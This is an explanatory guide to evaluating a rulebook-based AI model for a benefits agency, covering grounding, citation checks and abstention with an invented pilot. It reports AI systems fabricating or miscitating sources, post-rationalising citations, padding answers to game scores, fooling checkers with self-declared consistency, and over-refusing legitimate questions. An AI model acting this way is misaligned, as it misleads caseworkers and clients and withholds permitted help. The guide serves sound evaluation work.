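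A claim is supported if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Claims that the passage contradicts and claims that reviewers can't find in it both count as failures, but evaluators should record them separately. A contradiction suggests that the assistant misread the passage, while a claim that reviewers can't find may be invented or something the model learned in training. Sentences such as "I hope this helps" need no support, so reviewers should leave them out of the count. Counting them as supported would give a polite assistant a higher score than a terse one.

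Splitting matters because a checker can miss one false detail in a mostly true sentence. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence from a set of scientific claims attributed three effects on nerve cells to a gene variant. The source supported two of the effects and contradicted the third. An automatic checker accepted the whole sentence but rejected the false part when it was checked separately.

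*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three tests for splitting an answer into claims. The answer must imply every extracted claim, the claims must cover everything checkable in the answer, and each claim must make sense out of context. "The limit is six months" fails the last test because a reviewer who sees it alone can't tell which limit it means. This problem is common. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) screened examples from 14 public test sets and discarded about 42% because the statement was ambiguous or impossible to verify on its own.

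People find the labelling hard. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators over two rounds to label sentences against source documents. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two agreed. The researchers suspect that long documents caused the errors. The work is also slow. Seo and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per difficult example. At that pace, one reviewer would need 80 hours to check the agency's 1,200 claims.

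### Why 95% of claims is not 95% of answers

In the invented pilot, reviewers split the 400 answers into 1,200 claims and find support for 1,140 (95%). The 60 unsupported claims fall in 44 answers, so 11% of answers contain at least one, with a 95% interval of 8.3% to 14.4%. The agency should report both figures, because a manager who sees only "95% grounded" may assume that 95% of the answers are safe to use.

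The gap between the share of claims that are supported and the share of answers that are fully supported widens as answers get longer. If each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the share of answers with *n* claims that are fully supported is 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three claims and 60% for ten. For 95% of ten-claim answers to be fully supported, 99.5% of claims would need support.

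The agency's answers average three claims each, and 89% of answers have no unsupported claims. That is slightly better than the formula predicts, because unsupported claims in the same answer often share a cause. But if the 2,000 caseworkers ask harder questions and receive longer answers, the share of ungrounded answers could rise even if 95% of claims still have support.

### Grounded answers that are wrong

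The agency's reviewers can cross these results with their verdicts on whether each answer was faulty.

| | Faulty | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one ungrounded claim | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Every claim grounded | 16 | 340 | 356 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

An ungrounded claim is a useful warning, since 45% of the answers that contain one are faulty, compared with 4.5% of the rest. But 16 of the 36 faulty answers are fully grounded, so even a perfect grounding check would miss them. If the agency withheld every answer with an ungrounded claim, it would block 20 faulty answers and 24 acceptable ones, and 4.5% of the answers it released would still be faulty.

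A fully grounded answer can be wrong for several reasons, which the funeral grant can illustrate.

- **The passage is outdated.** The assistant retrieved the six-month limit from last year's rulebook, and the limit is now twelve months.
- **The passage is wrong for the case.** The rule applies to funerals in this country, but the client's father was buried abroad.
- **The passage is incomplete.** The next rule refuses the grant if the dead person's estate can pay, and the assistant did not retrieve it.

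Reviewers can find these faults only by looking beyond the stored passages to the current rulebook and the details of the case. They should count each cause separately, because the remedies differ. For outdated passages, the agency could copy the Government Digital Service, which filters its content before the search to prioritise authoritative, up-to-date pages. This filtering would not help a client whose circumstances fall under a different rule.

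These faults could become more common after expansion without changing the grounding score. An office that handles unusual cases would get more answers based on the wrong rule, and every claim in them might still match its source passage.

### How automatic checkers work

An entailment model is a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage implies the claim (supported), contradicts it (contradicted) or does neither (not found). Some versions only separate supported claims from the rest. These models can be small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers, which is useful when the questions contain clients' details.

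MiniCheck is a well-known specialised checker with seven billion parameters. Seo and colleagues found that it fell behind larger general-purpose models mainly on claims that require several steps of reasoning. This is a concern when checking answers against a benefits rulebook, where one rule may set a limit and another may define who counts towards it.

A judge-based check gives a judge model the passages, the answer and instructions for labelling. The instructions make a large difference, as Jacovi and colleagues found when they tried seven versions on about 400 responses that people had already labelled. GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded responses when it judged each response as a whole, but only 32% when it had to label every sentence and copy out the supporting excerpt.

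The stricter instructions also made GPT-4o wrongly reject 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%, and its overall accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. A team that chose its instructions by accuracy would therefore have picked the less strict version, which missed nearly every failure.

Seo and colleagues found that another inexpensive change, adding nine worked examples to the instructions, helped 11 of the 12 language models they tested. The agency could take its own examples from the rubric's trial.

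### How well checkers match people

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) updated the Google benchmark with newer judges and tested them on 320 responses that people had rated. The counts below follow from its published precision, recall and accuracy.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded responses caught | 33 of 68 (49%) | 46 of 68 (68%) |
| Grounded responses wrongly rejected | 42 of 252 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
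| Accuracy | 76% | 72% |

A judge that passed every response would have had an accuracy of 79%, higher than either of these two combinations. The two still had the highest macro-F1 of the combinations tested. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded responses.

If these error rates held for the agency's answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag about 20% of them as ungrounded and GPT-5 about 32%, though the true figure is 11%. As with any judge model, the agency would need to validate either one and correct its raw score. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

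In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries written by language models. Among the clear-cut sentences, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages found 72% of the unsupported ones, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were unsupported. MiniCheck found 26%. The annotators had collected the web pages while labelling, so GPT-5 had better evidence than it would normally find for itself.

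Ding and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both also used language models to choose which human labels to recheck. Like other selective adjudication, this can bias the final labels towards the models' verdicts, so the advantage of large models over MiniCheck may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

Chen and colleagues reported similar results for assistants that answer from documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, caught 82% of the ungrounded answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were ungrounded. Its F1 was 0.71 when the source text was under 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it was over 5,000. The F1 scores of the other five methods they tested fell more on long texts. An assistant that retrieves ten pages of rules for every question will be harder to check than one that retrieves a paragraph.

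Their paper also gives a good reason to distrust some advertised accuracy figures. A checker the researchers had trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.996 on a test set whose wrong answers were deliberately generated with a model, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on sets of naturally occurring errors. Before buying a checker, the agency should ask the supplier which kind of error it used in testing.

*INTRYGUE* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A language model's labels agreed with people's labels 80.8% of the time, and people agreed with one another 80.7% of the time. However, the researchers counted a label as correct only if all their annotators agreed on it. If they tested the model on those items alone, it had an easier task than the people did.

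### How splitting changes the score

A score based on the share of supported claims depends on how the text is split into claims. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies written by language models. They found that FActScore, the share of claims that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports, changed with the splitting method. The coarsest method produced an average of 20 valid claims per biography, and the finest 42.

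If the agency used a finer method that split every claim in two, and each failure stayed in one half, there would be 2,400 claims but still 60 failures. The share of supported claims would rise from 95% to 97.5%, while the number of ungrounded answers would remain 44. The figure per answer is therefore better for comparing two assistants, or two versions of the same one, though their answers should be of similar length.

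Splitting an answer into smaller claims does not always make a checker more accurate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit varies with the checker and the length of the text. The agency should choose its splitting method and checker together, test them on labelled answers and then leave both unchanged.

Splitting can also introduce errors if the model doing it adds a detail that was not in the answer. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that these errors are not counted against the assistant. They may matter little if the splitting method is good. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 split passages. Eleven had problems, most of them minor, and correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006.

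### Vague answers and missing points

An assistant can get a perfect grounding score by making few specific claims. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". Their benchmark counts such responses as failures even though they are grounded, which lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved one model out of first place.

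Padding has a similar effect. *Core* (2024) describes raising a per-claim score by adding vague or trivially true statements, or by repeating safe ones in other words. If the agency's assistant ended every answer with "Eligibility depends on the rules in force", there would be 1,600 claims and 60 failures, and support would rise to 96% without any improvement in the advice. *Core* proposes counting only informative claims, and counting each one once.

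Automatic checkers may have weaknesses of this kind too. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested whether adding phrases with no factual content, including a sentence declaring the summary consistent with its source, could raise checkers' scores. The agency could run the same test in an afternoon by adding such a sentence to a few dozen answers and rescoring them.

Omissions are more serious, because there is no claim to label. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't account for relevant information that a text leaves out. An answer that correctly explains who can claim a funeral grant but leaves out the deadline is fully grounded, yet it could cost a client the money.

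To measure omissions, reviewers need a list of the main points a correct answer should contain. Some of the agency's reviewers will already have written one before opening the assistant's answer. Completeness is the share of those points that appear in the assistant's answer, so three of four points scores 75%. Reviewers should mark any point whose absence would change what the client does, because an average would give a missing deadline the same weight as a missing phone number.

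The stored passages then help explain each omission. If a passage contained the deadline, the assistant left it out; otherwise, the search failed to find it.

### Disputed inferences and outside knowledge

Reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. Of the 1,749 examples that Seo and colleagues kept from the public test sets, at least 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also cites research in which new human labels substantially changed test results.

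Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous cases by cause. The most common cause was incomplete or indirect information in the document, followed by wording with more than one meaning, facts that only some readers know, and rounded numbers. Each could arise with the funeral grant. For example, reviewers might differ on whether a stepson is a "close relative", or whether "about half a year" is acceptable for a six-month deadline.

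The agency can settle many of these cases in its rubric, for example by requiring exact figures for any deadline or limit. For the rest, it should report the number of ungrounded answers twice, once counting the disputed claims as supported and once counting them as unsupported.

Statements that are true but come from outside the sources cause a related problem. Ding and colleagues gave a separate label to sentences that the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge. In one example, a news story said a golfer had won a green jacket and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament, which only people who follow golf would recognise as the same thing. About 9% of all sentences received this label.

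Researchers disagree on how to count answers that are true but unsupported by their sources. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) labels an answer as a hallucination only if a checkable statement in it is factually wrong, so absence from the reference text is not enough. Chen and colleagues count unsupported statements as failures even when they are true. The choice could affect many of the agency's 24 answers that are acceptable but ungrounded.

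For a benefits rulebook, the stricter rule is safer. A caseworker can't check a statement against a passage the assistant never had. The model may also keep repeating a rule it learned in training after the agency has changed the rulebook.

Reviewers should still look up each not-found claim in the full rulebook before they close the case. If the claim is there, the assistant's search probably missed the right passage, and better retrieval may fix the problem. If the claim is true but missing from the rulebook, the agency may want to add it. If it is false, the assistant has made up a rule, and the agency should find out how often that happens on each topic before deciding which topics to include in the expansion.

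## Checking citations

The grounding check covers everything the assistant retrieved, but a caseworker may see only a sentence followed by "(rule 12.3)". She can confirm that sentence only if rule 12.3 exists, its link opens and the rule contains the information. A citation also protects only the people who open it, and *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that just one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

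### Five checks in order

Reviewers can do the checks roughly in order from least to most effort. The first four apply to each citation, and a citation that fails any of the first three needs no further checking.

1. **The source exists.** The rulebook contains a rule with that number.
2. **The reference is right.** The link opens that rule, and any title, date or paragraph number matches it.
3. **The passage supports the claim.** This is the grounding test, applied only to the cited passage.
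4. **The source is authoritative and current.** The passage comes from the rulebook now in force, not from last year's edition or an old training slide.
5. **Every claim that needs a citation has one.** Reviewers have to start from the claims for this check, because a list of citations can't show what is missing.

In the invented pilot, the 400 answers contain 1,500 citations. The table shows how many are left after each of the first three checks.

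| Check | Citations that pass | Share of all 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule exists | 1,488 | 99% |
| The link opens that rule | 1,455 | 97% |
| The rule supports the claim | 1,275 | 85% |

An audit that stopped after the second check would report that 97% of citations work. It would miss 180 of the 225 bad ones.

The third check is quicker if the same reviewers have just done the grounding check, because they already know which rule supports each claim. If the assistant cites that rule, the citation passes. If it cites a different one, the reviewers need to read it, because two rules can support the same claim. This order also makes reviewers less likely to anchor on the assistant's citation.

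### Invented, dead and mistaken references

Early language models often made up references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) recounts a test in which the error rate fell from over 70% to under 50% between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Systems that search before they answer now invent far fewer. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations from AI agents working on biomedical research questions and found that about 35 (0.7%) were fabricated. But a judge model classified 15.9% of the real citations as pointing to a paper that did not support the claim. Checking only whether the cited papers existed would have caught roughly one in twenty of the bad citations.

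The fabricated citations were few but unevenly spread. Only 84.7% of the citations from one of the models, GLM-5.1, existed, and its fabrications were concentrated in clinical trial registration numbers. Rule numbers may carry a similar risk, since they are short, follow a pattern and are easy to make up.

A program can check rule numbers mechanically. Piccioli and colleagues used a parser to find the legal references in each Italian tax judgment and in the language model's output. They converted both sets to standard identifiers, so that different ways of writing the same reference would match, and deleted from the output any reference that the judgment did not contain. The agency could do the same with its rulebook and the passages retrieved for each answer.

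Such a filter would remove the 12 invented rule numbers and raise the share of good citations from 85.0% to 85.7%. It would not help a caseworker who needed the right rule, because the claim would now have no citation. The agency should therefore run the counts before filtering, to assess the assistant, and again afterward, to assess what caseworkers see.

A broken link in an assistant's citations may point to a page that has since disappeared or to one that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two by looking up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Across ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of links did not open. Between 3% and 13% of all links neither opened nor had an archived copy, and the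 researchers classed these as invented.

Separating broken links that once worked from those that never existed helps to identify the cause. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's research agent were broken, but roughly two-thirds of those had once worked, which suggests that the agent found real pages through an out-of-date index. Every broken link from GPT-4.1 appeared to be invented. A fresher index would help with outdated links but not with invented ones.

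The researchers call their rate of invented links a lower bound, but this is debatable because real pages that the archive never copied also count as invented, which raises the rate.

Three models were also given a tool for testing links while they wrote. Broken links fell to under 1% of the total, although a smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool is an easy and worthwhile fix for broken links, but a model can pass the test by switching to any page that opens, even one that does not support the claim.

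Error rates can also depend on the kind of source. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, reviewers could fully verify about 62% of GPT-5's references to journal articles in one test condition, but only 36% of its references to books. If the agency's assistant cites both the rulebook and internal circulars, a combined error rate may hide more frequent errors in its citations to the circulars.

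### Authority and date

A real passage can support a claim and still be the wrong source to cite. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which concerns health information, treats a source's adequacy for the user's situation and intended action as a separate question. For health claims, adequacy depends on the study's design, its date, the people it covered and the institution behind it. For the agency, it depends mainly on whether the rule is in force, whether it covers this kind of client and whether the document has any authority.

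An outdated rule about entitlements looks the same as a current one. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and reported the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Some answers presented outdated information as current, and others applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results by TRT Haber, gives an example close to the agency's work. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly support rate for asylum seekers as £8.86, more than a year after it had changed to £9.95. A citation to an old page with the £8.86 rate would pass the first three checks.

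The agency's reviewers should record the edition of every rule cited. Suppose 30 of the 1,275 supporting citations lead to last year's rulebook. Some of those rules will not have changed, so the answers are still right, but the caseworker can't tell which ones from the citations. That leaves 1,245 of 1,500 citations, or 83%, that are both supporting and current.

The authority of cited sources may become a bigger problem after expansion. Forty caseworkers in one office might need only the national rulebook. If the agency adds local guidance, circulars and forms for the other offices, some of these documents will repeat a rule loosely or contradict it, and the assistant may cite those instead. The agency should rank its documents by authority before the rollout, so that reviewers can mark a citation as weak when a better source was available.

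### Citation precision and citation recall

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, in which a reviewer reads a statement and a source and decides whether the statement is true according to that source. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores answers with citations on two measures that later papers have widely adopted.

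- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. For the agency, this is 1,275 / 1,500 = 85%.
- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their own citations fully support. For the agency, this is 950 / 1,200 = 79%.

Precision measures how often a citation supports its claim when a caseworker opens it, and recall measures how much of the answer she could confirm by opening every citation. Cross-tabulating recall with the grounding results shows why both checks are necessary.

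| | Own citations fully support it | Own citations do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded claims | 950 | 190 | 1,140 |
| Ungrounded claims | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 950 | 250 | 1,200 |

The assistant retrieved passages that support the 190 claims in the top row, but left the claims uncited or miscited them. Suppose 70 have no citation, 80 have citations that support none of the claim, and 40 have citations that support only part of it. Since the search already found the support, the agency could ask its supplier to change how the assistant attaches citations, and then measure again. The other 60 claims need a different remedy, because the retrieved passages contained nothing to cite.

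When a caseworker can't confirm a claim from its citations, the claim is still grounded 76% of the time (190 of 250), so a failed citation is weak evidence that the claim is wrong. Caseworkers who reject every claim they can't confirm will reject a lot of good advice. But if they learn that bad citations are usually harmless, they may start ignoring them and accept some of the 60 ungrounded claims.

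As with grounding, the agency should also report the share of answers in which every claim has full citation support. If failures were independent, that share would be only about half for answers with three claims (0.79³ = 0.49).

Some papers, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine the two measures into a citation F1. The agency's would be 82%. The combined score is convenient for ranking models but not very useful for a decision, because an assistant that cites too little can get the same score as one that cites the wrong rules.

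### Partial support and rival definitions

Suppose an assistant claims, "A couple can have savings of up to 8,000," and cites only rule 9.1. That rule sets a limit of 5,000 for a single person. Rule 9.4 adds 3,000 for a partner, so the claim depends on both rules.

Under the agency's definitions, this citation counts towards precision because it supports part of the claim, but the claim does not count towards recall. ALCE uses a stricter rule for precision, counting a citation only if all the claim's citations together support it fully and that citation contributes to the support. The lone citation to rule 9.1 would not count. If 60 of the agency's 1,275 supporting citations belong to claims with only partial support, the stricter rule would lower precision from 85% to 81%.

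The choice of definition can matter far more than that. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's measures and with its own. GPT-3.5 Turbo's citation precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under the paper's. It was 22 points behind the small model Llama 2 7B under ALCE's definition but 2 points ahead under the paper's. The models are old, but the definition still matters when comparing two suppliers' figures. The agency should ask each supplier how it defines citation precision or, better still, score both products itself.

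Partial support is also difficult for automatic scorers. ALCE uses an entailment model, which matched human labels on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. When it marked a citation as irrelevant, it was wrong about a third of the time, which its developers attribute to the model failing to recognise partial support. A current judge model may well do better, but the agency should still test it on labelled citations, including some that support only part of a claim.

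### What tests of deployed systems have found

Published results vary widely, partly because the studies count different things. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) put 1,200 medical questions to five models available in January 2024. They had GPT-4 compare each statement with the sources, and its judgments agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

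The four models without web access produced valid links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but about 30% of its statements had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. The test was lenient, because a statement passed if any source in the response supported it, even one attached to a different sentence. The agency's recall would be higher than 79% under this test, because some of its 190 miscited claims will have the right rule cited elsewhere in the answer.

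Law is closer to benefits work, since both depend on the exact wording of rules that change. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so these figures are not citation error rates. They do show that a specialist product with a curated library can have serious problems, even if its supplier promises that retrieval has solved them.

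*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, describes the largest of these tests to rely on human reviewers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 responses about news, in 14 languages, that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the responses. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the others, so the overall rate doesn't describe any one product well. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish replication had similar results.

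Part of Gemini's problem may come from the test questions, which asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. In 54% of its responses, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, typically by saying that information came from the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU report suggests that Gemini was responding to the wording of that request. The agency's assistant could make similar claims if its instructions tell it to rely on the rulebook, so reviewers should treat "according to the rulebook" without a rule number as a missing citation.

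The journalists also objected to the choice of sources. One response about Chinese exports cited an eBay listing, and others presented satire as fact. Some responses listed sources they never referred to in the text. Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that looked thorough but did not support the text.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models on 130 research questions that required web searches. A program extracted each citation and opened the link. A judge model then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts attributed to it. The table shows four of the models.

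| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

These support rates are probably somewhat too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the uncited sentences before it, some of which the source may not have been meant to cover. The judge also marked unclear cases as unsupported. Neither seems enough to explain GPT-5.4's 52-point gap between working links and supported facts.

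Citations got worse when Onweller and colleagues let models search more. As they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, though the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine. They tested only two models, so this may not be true of every system. The agency can check for the same pattern by comparing citation precision on answers that drew on two or three passages with precision on those that drew on ten. If precision drops, expanding to offices with more complicated cases will probably lower it overall.

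| Study | Systems | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 with web search, 2024 | A statement that no source in the response supported | About 30% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Specialist legal tools | A response that was wrong or cited a source that did not support it | 17% to 33% |
| EBU | Four free assistants, 2025 | A response with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
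| Onweller and colleagues | 11 proprietary models | A cited claim that the page did not support | 23% to 61% |

The agency can't use any of these rates as a pass mark, because the units differ and most of the systems searched the open web. An assistant that searches only one well-organised rulebook has an easier task and should do better.

### Support and actual use

A cited document can support a claim without having influenced the model's answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document did both. For example, a model may answer "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany based on its training, then cite a document that agrees. They call this post-rationalisation, and to the reader it looks the same as a faithful citation.

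The researchers tested whether Command R+, a model Cohere designed for answering from documents, was matching words instead of using the content when it cited. After the model had answered a question with citations, they added a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they took this as a sign of word matching.

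When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 12% is the more convincing evidence, because a random document with two words added should not be cited, whereas a relevant document may become a reasonable citation once it contains the answer. The abstract's statement that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness therefore goes beyond the experiment, which measured how often one model cited documents that the researchers had altered.

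How the model reached an answer hardly matters to a caseworker checking it today. She needs to know whether rule 12.3 supports what she is about to tell the client.

Whether a model answers from the rules or from memory matters more over the life of the system, because rules change. A model that answers from memory and then looks for a matching rule will score well on citation precision as long as its memory agrees with the rulebook. When the deadline for a funeral grant moves from six months to twelve, the model may still write "six months" and cite the new rule. A pilot run between rule changes would not reveal this error.

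The agency can test for this problem. Wallat and colleagues point out that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a model that relied on it should change its answer or turn to other evidence. Evaluators could change 50 deadlines and limits to other plausible values in a private copy of the rulebook, then ask the assistant about each one. If it gives the old figure and cites the altered rule five times, about one in ten future rule changes might produce a wrong answer with a convincing reference. If it follows the altered rule all 50 times, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. The test takes a day or two, and for a benefits agency it is more useful than trying to find out how the model produced each citation in the pilot.

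### How citation scores mislead

Counting working links is the easiest way to check citations, but also the least informative. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes an experiment in which the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots for the day's news in Quebec every day for a month. They gave him 839 links, of which 311 led to an article. Only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. The success rate was therefore 17%, but it would have been 37% if he had only checked whether the links led to articles.

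Adding citations can raise recall while lowering precision. Suppose the agency's assistant retrieved five passages for every answer and attached all five to every claim. Recall would rise from 79% to 95%, the same as the grounding rate, because the citations for each grounded claim would always include its support. If only one of the five passages supported each grounded claim, precision would drop to 1,140 / 6,000 = 19%, and the caseworker would have to read all five. A supplier who reports only recall could present this as an improvement.

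As with grounding, trivial statements can raise both scores. If each answer also stated that the agency runs the scheme, with a correct citation, precision would be 1,675 / 1,900 = 88% and recall 1,350 / 1,600 = 84%. Wallat and colleagues describe a real case in which a model was asked how long a character in a novel was in a coma. It cited documents for the book's title but none for "three months", the only part the user had asked about. Reviewers should mark the claim that answers the user's question and report recall separately for those claims.

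More citations don't necessarily mean more careful sourcing. Rao and colleagues tested three models on questions from experts. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but GPT-5.1's links failed to open about twice as often as Gemini's.

Citing whole documents makes the scores almost meaningless. If the assistant cited the entire rulebook after every claim, at least 95% of its citations would be technically correct, but no caseworker could use them. Broadcasters in the EBU study made the same complaint about links to a site's front page or to a page listing everything on a topic. The agency should decide in advance how specific a citation must be. A sensible unit is a numbered rule, or a single paragraph if the rule runs to several pages. Anything broader should count as a failure.

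No single citation can support a claim that the rulebook lacks a rule, so reviewers have to search the full rulebook to check these claims and count them separately. In one response in the EBU study, Perplexity reported that a Georgian broadcaster's site had no information about a disputed gesture by Elon Musk, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made it. An assistant could similarly find no rule about stepchildren in its five passages and tell the caseworker that stepchildren are not eligible.

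Finally, a citation that was right during the pilot can become wrong later. If the agency inserts a new rule 12.3 and the old one becomes 12.4, every stored link to 12.3 will still open, but it will show the wrong rule. Reviewers can avoid this by using the edition recorded in the pilot's log, but caseworkers may reopen a saved answer months later and follow the outdated link. The agency can give each rule an identifier that stays the same when rules are renumbered, and show the edition date beside every citation. After each update to the rulebook, it can rerun a fixed set of questions to check whether the citations still point to the right rules.

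## Measuring when the system declines to answer

Grounding and citation checks cover only the answers the assistant gives. In the agency's sample of 500 questions, they leave out the 100 that the assistant declined, and they don't show whether it should have declined some of the 400 it answered.

### Kinds of abstention

The table gives an invented example of each way the assistant can decline, in full or in part.

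| Kind | Example | What reviewers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | A caseworker asks about parking permits, which another authority issues. | Does the rulebook really not cover the topic? |
| No source | The assistant reports that it found no rule on stepchildren. | Is there a rule that the search missed? |
| Ambiguous question | A caseworker asks "Can she claim?" without naming a benefit. | Do earlier messages make the meaning clear? |
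| Clarifying question | The assistant asks whether the client rents her home. | Does the answer depend on this? |
| Partial answer | The assistant gives the savings limit but says that it can't confirm the tenancy condition. | Could it have answered the rest? |
| Safety refusal | A filter blocks a question about a client whose partner assaulted her. | Was this a normal part of the job? |

Safety refusals need their own entry in the log, because they may come from the model provider's filter rather than the rulebook. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) shows how badly a filter can interfere with legitimate work. On RareBench, a rare-disease diagnosis test, three other models refused nothing and put the right diagnosis first in 21% to 28% of cases. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.36%, but only six of its responses got past the filter, so the score barely measures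 its ability to diagnose.

For its main count, the agency treats a response as an answer if a caseworker could act on it as it stands. It should also check how each exchange ends after a clarifying question, because a question that leads to a correct answer is different from one that leads to no answer. The Government Digital Service added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat after noticing that some users got no answer because of how they phrased their question.

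### Finding the unanswerable questions

To judge whether a system was right to decline, reviewers have to look for the answer themselves. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* describes two assessors doing this for a chatbot that answered questions about a written medical case. They counted a decline as appropriate if the case did not contain the information.

The agency's reviewers look up all 500 questions in the rulebook before they see the assistant's responses. They find 50 unanswerable, because the rulebook does not cover them or they are too vague. Checking only the 100 questions the assistant declined would be quicker, but would miss any unanswerable questions it answered.

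Fifty questions are too few for a precise result, so the agency should also build a test set of questions it knows are unanswerable. It can delete a rule from a private copy of the rulebook, then ask a question that depends on that rule. *RefusalBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that answer from documents, builds part of its test in a similar way. It starts with 100 questions that all the leading models it tested could answer, then alters them. If a model fails on an altered version, the difficulty of the original question is unlikely to be the reason. The benchmark counts a refusal as correct only if the model also gives the right reason.

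The test set should include the original question alongside each altered one. Otherwise, an assistant that declined every question would get a perfect score. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench, a large public benchmark, mixes answerable and unanswerable questions for this reason. *EARS* (2026) cautions that altered questions may not resemble real requests or reflect the limits of a particular system. The agency should therefore use the test set to find weaknesses and the pilot's log to estimate how often they matter.

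### Coverage, selective accuracy and over-refusal

| | Answerable | Unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | 390 | 10 | 400 |
| Assistant declines | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The agency needs four figures from its invented pilot.

- **Coverage** is the share of questions the assistant answers: 400 / 500 = 80%.
- **Selective accuracy** is the share of its answers that are acceptable: 364 / 400 = 91%.
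- **Over-refusal** is the share of answerable questions it declines: 60 / 450 = 13%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 17%.
- **Missed abstention** is the share of unanswerable questions it answers: 10 / 50 = 20%, with an interval of 11% to 33%.

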